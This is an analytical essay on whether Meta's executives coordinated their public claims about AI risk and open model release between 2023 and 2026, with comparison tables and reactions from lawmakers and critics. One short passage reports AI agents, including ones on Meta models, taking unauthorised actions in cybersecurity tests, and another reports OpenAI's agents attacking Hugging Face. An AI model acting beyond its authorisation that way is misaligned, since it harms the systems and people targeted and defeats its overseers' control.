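Wang published both posts from his own account, whereas Meta had published Zuckerberg's letter on its corporate newsroom in eight languages, according to PPC Land's *Zuckerberg's 6,500-word AI letter never mentions advertising once*. Unlike the essay, the letter commits Meta to specific actions. Wang's follow-up is a better guide to Meta's position than the essay because it discusses the company's record and cites its chief executive in support. Raj, ETV Bharat and TheWrap quote no one from Meta's policy staff.

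### Responses in Congress and from critics

Two members of Congress used the essay to argue for laws that would end Wang's project. Representative Yassamin Ansari, an Arizona Democrat, wrote the same day that Congress should pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence, and that this "can't wait until 2027". Senator Bernie Sanders called on the new Democratic majority to do both and to stop data centre construction.

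In September, Sanders and Representative Greg Casar had already introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which would prohibit anyone from developing or deploying superintelligence, pause advanced AI development until federal safety rules existed, and create a new cabinet-level agency. The essay gave supporters of a ban a useful industry source to cite, but the reported reactions don't show that it changed anyone's mind.

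Will Fithian, a statistician at the University of California, Berkeley, agreed with "the thrust of this essay" but criticised Wang for not saying that Meta would slow down or stop, or that governments should make it do so. Fithian wanted companies to stop training frontier models at once and the United States to negotiate an international deal with China.

Fithian's criticism is fair. An executive who runs one of the laboratories involved and thinks the next year will shape humanity's future could at least say what his laboratory will do that year. But Fithian's remedy depends on an agreement that might take more than a year to reach, and an American halt in the meantime would be the outcome Zuckerberg warned about in August.

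Others rejected the premise, including the physicist Chanda Prescod-Weinstein, who wrote that "there is no risk superintelligence is coming" and that the danger was the people who control the technology. Clegg made a similar argument in 2023, though Prescod-Weinstein aimed hers at companies like Meta.

### What was left of Clegg's position

| Clegg in 2023 | Meta in 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Warnings concern models that "don't currently exist", and there is time to prepare | Superintelligence is "arriving", and the next year matters greatly (Wang) | Dropped |
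| Language models are "auto-fill tools" without autonomy | Agents will work for their owners day and night (Zuckerberg) | Dropped |
| A few companies should not control AI | Superintelligence should be spread as widely as possible | Kept |
| Governments should not restrict the technology too early | Governments should not delay American releases | Kept, for a new reason |
| Llama 2 can't build a biological weapon | Governments should control the physical materials | Replaced |
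| Elections and other present problems should come first | Elections are not among the risks listed in Zuckerberg's letter | Dropped |
| No comparable proposal | Agencies should get interim versions of models, and boards should approve safety criteria | New |

Clegg's literal statement may still be true, since nobody has shown that a superintelligence exists, but Meta stopped offering the reassurance he drew from it. The autonomy he said was missing had also begun to appear in a limited form. The Indian Express reported that, before Zuckerberg's letter came out, agents running on models from several companies, including Meta, had taken unauthorised actions during cybersecurity tests.

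Clegg had defended open release largely by arguing that the models were weak. Zuckerberg recommended wide distribution of models that he expected to be extremely strong, so he argued from the balance of power instead. He wrote that if one person had a superintelligent hacker, nobody else's systems would be safe, but if everyone had one, people would find and repair the flaws first.

There is some evidence for this in cybersecurity. When OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, commercial models treated the attack logs as suspicious, and Hugging Face analysed them with GLM 5.2, a Chinese open-weight model it could run itself. A defender can also patch thousands of computers in a day, but nobody can protect people exposed to a new pathogen that quickly, so giving everyone the same biological expertise would help an attacker sooner than a defender. And if Wang is right that people can't control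 something a thousand times more capable than themselves, giving each person a copy would not put any of them in charge of it.

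## How far Meta's public line was coordinated

In July 2023 Clegg said that the AI systems people feared did not exist, and in November 2026 Wang wrote that superintelligence was arriving. Between those dates Sherman, LeCun, Kaplan and Zuckerberg also gave governments or the public their views. An official who heard much the same reassurance from three people at Meta had reason to ask whether each had reached it independently or one of them had written it for the others.

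### Three possibilities

Large companies brief their spokesmen, so Meta probably coordinated what its executives said on most subjects. What matters here is whether that extended to claims about the risks of AI. There are three possibilities, and each predicts something different:

- The executives simply agreed with each other. They would then give different reasons in their own words, contradict each other on details, and go on saying the same things after leaving Meta.
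- They worked from a shared brief, such as talking points from the global affairs office. Similar phrases and figures would then appear within weeks of each other, and the speakers would leave out the same awkward facts.
- Zuckerberg or his deputies directed them. The message would then change soon after Zuckerberg's own views did, and somebody would clear unusual statements beforehand or correct them afterwards.

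More than one of these can be true. For instance, a policy team could base a brief on the chief scientist's sincere opinions. Shared omissions are ambiguous too, because two people who agree may both leave out a fact they consider unimportant.

### Eleven statements compared

The table shows which of six claims appear in each of Meta's main statements. "Partly" means the speaker made a weaker or narrower version of the claim, "Contrary" means he said something that conflicts with it, and a dash means his published words don't include it. Zuckerberg and Wang are marked contrary on the claim that the feared systems don't exist, because Clegg had used it to reassure people and they expected superintelligence soon. LeCun's entries come from *Maintenance of international peace and security* (2024), the verbatim record of the UN Security Council meeting he briefed on 19 December 2024.

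| Speaker and date | Audience | Current models are weak | Feared systems do not exist | Present harms come first | Openness makes AI safer | Regulate uses, not models | Advanced AI could do severe harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clegg, summer 2023 | BBC listeners, Financial Times readers | Yes | Yes | – | Yes | – | Partly |
| Meta's written reply, October 2023 | UK government | Partly | – | – | Yes | – | Partly |
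| Clegg, October–November 2023 | British press and radio | – | Yes | Yes | – | Yes | – |
| Sherman, November 2023 | House of Lords committee | – | Yes | – | Yes | Contrary | Partly |
| Clegg, 2024 | Chatham House | Yes | Yes | – | – | – | Partly |
| Sherman, June 2024 | California lawmakers | – | – | – | – | Partly | – |
| LeCun, December 2024 | UN Security Council | Yes | Yes | – | Yes | Partly | Contrary |
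| Kaplan, February and July 2025 | EU officials and press | – | – | – | – | – | – |
| Sherman, February 2026 | UK human rights committee | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly | Yes |
| Zuckerberg, August 2026 | Public letter | Contrary | Contrary | – | Yes | Partly | Yes |
| Wang, November 2026 | Readers of X | Contrary | Contrary | – | – | – | Yes |

The most widely shared claim was that openness makes AI safer. Clegg, Sherman, LeCun and Zuckerberg all made it, and it also appears in the written reply. Only Clegg said outright that present harms should come first and that governments should regulate uses of AI, and he said both in the days around the Bletchley summit.

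Autumn 2023 is the best period for testing whether Meta's executives worked from a shared brief, because the written reply, Clegg's interviews and Sherman's testimony all came within about four weeks. They overlap surprisingly little. The reply left out Clegg's complaint about speculation, and Sherman accepted compulsory assessments of models thirteen days after Clegg had argued against regulating the technology itself. A strict brief would surely have covered what form regulation should take, since that mattered a great deal to Meta.

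### Shared facts and shared omissions

Meta's statements on openness do seem to draw on common material. In June 2023 Clegg said Meta had released more than 1,000 AI models, libraries and data sets over a decade. In October Meta told the British government it had released "over a thousand models and frameworks" in the same period. Staff in any company reuse a good statistic, so the repeated figure shows only that somebody kept a stock of facts about openness.

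Sherman told the Communications and Digital Committee that the internet's core technology was open source and that people considered it secure for that reason. Thirteen months later, LeCun told the Security Council that the internet's software infrastructure was open source and that open platforms had historically been more secure than proprietary ones. Programmers had been making this argument for decades, so each man could have made it independently.

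LeCun also said there was no evidence that current AI posed a significantly greater threat than search engines and textbooks. Less than seven weeks later, Meta published its first Frontier AI Framework, which measured a model's danger by how much it added to what people could already do with textbooks, the internet and existing AI. The Framework and the briefing may share a source inside Meta, but testers at other companies made similar comparisons.

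It is more striking that nobody who argued for openness in 2023 or 2024 volunteered that Meta can't take back a model after publishing its weights. Clegg and Sherman did not mention it even when asked about control, and the written reply left it out. LeCun told the Security Council that people had downloaded Llama 650 million times and published 85,000 models derived from it. He presented these figures as proof of success, without mentioning that Meta could not take those copies back.

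Either a shared brief or self-interest could explain this pattern. People would leave out their product's most awkward feature without written instructions, particularly when, as in LeCun's case, no one is questioning them.

### LeCun's statements to governments

LeCun attended Bletchley with Clegg. In his essay for the Blavatnik School of Government, Ciaran Martin wrote that Meta pressed the optimistic case there "in force", with LeCun at the scientific end and Clegg at the political and regulatory end. This split may only reflect that LeCun was a scientist and Clegg a politician, though it sounds like a planned division of labour. Martin doesn't report what either of them said at the summit.

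The Security Council briefing is better evidence, because the UN published a verbatim record. Antony Blinken, the US secretary of state, presided and introduced LeCun as Meta's chief AI scientist and a professor at New York University. The UN secretary-general, António Guterres, had just told members that every moment of delay in setting up international guardrails increased the risk for everyone. LeCun spoke next and said there was "no evidence that current forms of AI present any existential risk".

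#### His reasons and Clegg's

LeCun gave technical reasons. He said current systems did not understand the physical world, had no persistent memory, could not really reason or plan, and learned new skills more slowly than people or even animals. Before Bletchley, Clegg had relied on history and politics, and had described the technology as auto-fill without naming anything a model can't do.

LeCun's reasons were therefore easier to check, and some have held up poorly. In the month of his briefing, OpenAI's o3 was solving the competition problems that surprised Wang. The long software tasks that METR reported in 2026 are hard to reconcile with the claim that these systems can't plan. LeCun could reply that such tasks happen on a computer and that his point about the physical world still stands.

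The two men also disagreed about the future of AI. In 2023 Clegg wrote about frontier models that might in theory reach superintelligence. LeCun told the Council there was "no question" that AI would one day match and surpass human intellect, but with systems very different from current ones. He thought this would probably happen over the next decade or two and that the systems would remain under human control. He said guardrails would shape their behaviour much as inviolable laws would shape human behaviour.

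He did not explain to the Council how engineers would make the guardrails inviolable, and most of his disagreement with people such as Hinton depends on that question. Pointing out what today's models can't do doesn't help resolve it, because he expected later models to reason, remember and plan. Clegg was more cautious on this point, conceding in 2024 that the "distant apocalypse" might happen.

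The promise of superintelligence in LeCun's speech sounds like his own opinion, since a policy team trying to calm governments would hardly have chosen to include it. His closing request was much closer to Meta's usual position. He asked governments to align their regulations so that they did not hinder anyone developing or deploying open-source foundation models.

LeCun also drew on history, comparing AI to the printing press at the Security Council. He repeated the comparison more combatively at the VivaTech conference in Paris after he had left Meta. According to the French Tech Journal's *LLM-pilled*, he recalled that the Catholic Church and the Ottoman Empire had tried to resist printing, and he called anyone who would block language models as dangerous a "medieval obscurantist". The printing press comparison has the same weakness as Clegg's comparison with the bicycle.

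#### After he left

LeCun kept the same views on openness and safety after he left Meta. On 26 January 2026, weeks after his departure, he gave evidence in the House of Lords to an informal all-party parliamentary group on AI. APPG AI's *AI Horizon Scanning* (2026) lists him as executive chairman of his new company, AMI Labs. At the Security Council he had proposed that data centres around the world train a free, universal model together. At VivaTech he was promoting Project Tapestry, a scheme for developing an open model jointly through an industry group called the AI Alliance. He held to these views while Meta was turning away from open release, so he can't simply have been repeating the company's line.

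A month after that session, Sherman cited LeCun to the Joint Committee on Human Rights when asked about Hinton's warnings. This is the clearest evidence that Meta's policy staff used a scientist's argument. Sherman left out LeCun's opinion that language models were a dead end.

### Who decided inside Meta

Zuckerberg decided to publish models after his executives disagreed about it. The New York Times (2023) reported that the legal and policy teams worried that open release might give people with bad intentions access to powerful technology, and that Meta would take the blame. Jennifer Newstead, then chief legal officer, told Zuckerberg that open release could attract regulators who were already scrutinizing the company, according to two people familiar with her concerns.

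Meta's leadership later debated every week whether to open-source Llama 2. LeCun said at VivaTech that he and Andrew Bosworth, the chief technology officer, had argued strongly for it until Zuckerberg said, "Yeah, we're going to open source Llama 2. Tell me how." LeCun was on the winning side and told the story years afterwards, so he may have simplified it. Still, both accounts describe an argument inside the company and a decision by Zuckerberg.

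Meta's staff had therefore raised in private much the same objection that Hall raised in public. Clegg was in charge of policy and had probably heard it before the BBC put Hall's version to him. He was entitled to disagree, or to think that the company had dealt with it. But an official reading the published extracts of the interview would not have learned that Meta's lawyers and policy staff had been worried too.

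#### LeCun's freedom to speak

Any control Zuckerberg had over what senior people at Meta said about AI was weak in LeCun's case. In 2025, while still at Meta, LeCun said on a podcast that "we are not going to get to human-level AI just by scaling LLMs" (Fortune, 2025). Quartz wrote that Zuckerberg's memo about superintelligence coming into sight put the two men on course for conflict.

LeCun had an unusual job, though. Digital Watch's *Steering the future of AI* quotes him saying it was the best in the company because "I have nobody reporting to me". A policy executive who contradicted Zuckerberg to a regulator would have had a harder time.

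As he left Meta, LeCun told the Financial Times about some pressure. The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do* quotes him as saying he was sure that many people at Meta, "including perhaps Alex [Wang]", would prefer him not to tell the world that language models were a dead end. "I'm sure" and "perhaps" suggest he was guessing what colleagues wanted, and he did not mention an order. He said staying had become "politically difficult". By then he was speaking more frankly about the company, and admitted that its team had "fudged a little bit" the published test results for Llama 4 by using different models for different tests.

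The one formal control in these accounts applied to research papers, not to what anyone told governments about risk. Huang and Weinberg reported in The Information that in 2025 Meta began requiring extra review before its FAIR laboratory could publish, which some staff saw as a new limit on their freedom. Meta wanted the laboratory to contribute more to its products, and published research can help competitors. According to The Decoder's *Meta's Yann LeCun reportedly clashed with the company over new publication rules*, LeCun considered stepping down that September, partly because Meta had named someone else chief scientist of its superintelligence laboratory.

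#### Did anyone correct a speaker?

The day after his essay, Wang published a second post that defended Meta's record and repeated Zuckerberg's proposal on computing power. This post is the closest thing to a correction. Somebody at Meta may have asked him to write it, but he could also have been answering critics who had already complained that he hadn't said what Meta would do.

Sherman's remarks are a counterexample to a coordinated line. Seven months after Zuckerberg's memo, he was still telling parliamentarians that extreme risks were remote and that there was time. He also said that "my company and other companies" often talked about superintelligence as though it would arrive all at once, a mild criticism of how Zuckerberg had been talking. Either Zuckerberg was not directing the message, his direction had not reached Sherman, or he was content with a calmer message for Parliament.

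#### What Clegg has said since leaving

Clegg should be the best witness to how far Meta coordinated its public line. His publisher, Penguin, describes him in its biography *Nick Clegg* as Meta's "chief policy decision-maker" and its main contact with governments. If that is right, he set the global affairs office's line on AI, subject to Zuckerberg, and a brief from that office would have reflected his opinions anyway. Publishers flatter their authors, so the quoted phrase may overstate his authority.

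Clegg published a book, *How to Save the Internet*, in 2025. Semafor reported that it was not a tell-all and that it praised Zuckerberg heavily, while The Spectator complained that Clegg kept avoiding the questions most readers would want him to answer. The reviewer at Tech Policy Press found it hard to tell what he "genuinely thinks about anything".

The book describes one occasion when Clegg and Zuckerberg made Meta's case to a head of state, a 2024 meeting with the French president, Emmanuel Macron. Clegg arranged the meeting, which included a presentation of the company's AI work, and thought it could hardly have raised Macron's faith in AI.

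Clegg has also disagreed with Meta about America's place in the world. He told Semafor he doubted that American technology would prevail unhindered, and his book criticises the belief that the United States can keep dominating. In August 2026 Zuckerberg treated American leadership as the main reason not to delay new models. Clegg may have held his view while he was at Meta, but he expressed it after he had left, when he risked nothing by doing so.

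#### Where there is no direct evidence

The hearings, the speeches and LeCun's interviews contain no direct evidence that Meta wrote a common brief on the dangers of AI, that Zuckerberg told anyone what to say to governments about those dangers, or that anyone needed approval for a speech. Such a brief may still have existed, since spokesmen seldom discuss their briefing notes.

Some official records might help a little. British departments publish lists of ministers' meetings with outside organisations, and American lobbyists file quarterly reports on the subjects they raise and the money they spend. The British lists could show that Meta's staff met ministers in the weeks before Bletchley, where Clegg says he complained to Sunak and Dowden in person. But the entries usually give little more than a date, a name and a short description, so they would be poor evidence of what anyone said.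 Internal emails would be much better evidence, but companies rarely release them unless a court or legislature forces them to.

### Other explanations

#### Like-minded people

Companies tend to attract people who like their products. According to the Spectator's review, optimism about technology was one of three reasons Clegg gave for accepting his job at Facebook. Someone with that outlook will find warnings of extinction unconvincing even without a company briefing.

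Meta can't have hired its 2023 spokesmen for their views on extinction, because they had all joined by 2018, before ministers were asking about it. Selection explains the later change better than it explains the 2023 line. Zuckerberg put Wang in charge of superintelligence in 2025, and LeCun, who thought the approach was wrong, left within months. Choosing who spoke for Meta would have reduced Zuckerberg's need to tell them what to say.

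#### Commercial interest

Meta's speakers gave many different reasons, but they all resisted rules that could stop or delay a release:

| Speaker | What he opposed | His main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Clegg, 2023 | Restrictions on the technology itself | Too early |
| Sherman, 2023 | Licences for the most capable models | Only large companies could manage them |
| Sherman, 2024 | California's SB 1047 | No agreed tests, and liability for other people's misuse |
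| LeCun, 2024 | Rules that hinder open models | Every culture needs AI it can adapt |
| Kaplan, 2025 | The EU's code of practice | Legal uncertainty and competition |
| Zuckerberg, 2026 | Even a month's delay to American releases | American leadership |

In 2023 and 2024 the speakers said that AI models were weak or that dangerous ones were far off. By August 2026 Zuckerberg was saying nearly the opposite, but he still opposed delay. A common interest would produce this pattern, whereas a shared belief about how dangerous AI is should have appeared regularly among their reasons. Microsoft's support for licences in 2023 also fits this explanation, because licences would have been harder on companies that gave their models away.

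This explanation has two problems. Each speaker was responding to a different proposal, so their objections would naturally differ. LeCun also still opposes restrictions now that Meta no longer pays him, although they would hurt his own plans for a shared open model.

If the commercial explanation is right, Meta should also have become less enthusiastic about openness once it had something to sell. By December 2025 it was considering a closed model that customers would pay for, according to Bloomberg's *Inside Meta's Tilt From Open Source Toward Make-Money AI Model* (2025). Two months later, Sherman was slightly less enthusiastic about open release than when he appeared before the Lords in 2023.

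#### Different audiences

Some of the differences depend on the audience. At the Security Council, LeCun talked about languages, cultures and climate change. At a technology conference, he accused companies like Anthropic of "basically lobbying" to make open source illegal. His underlying view was the same both times. Kaplan spoke about competitiveness in Brussels, while Lord Rook asked Sherman directly about extinction.

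The audience might also explain why Clegg and Sherman disagreed in November 2023. Sherman answered straight after a Microsoft witness who proposed licences, and a flat objection would have looked obstructive, so he may have offered compulsory self-assessment as a milder alternative. He opposed a similar duty in SB 1047 the following June and proposed none to the human rights committee in 2026. Clegg's radio interview may therefore have been closer to what Meta wanted from governments than Sherman's more careful answer to Parliament.
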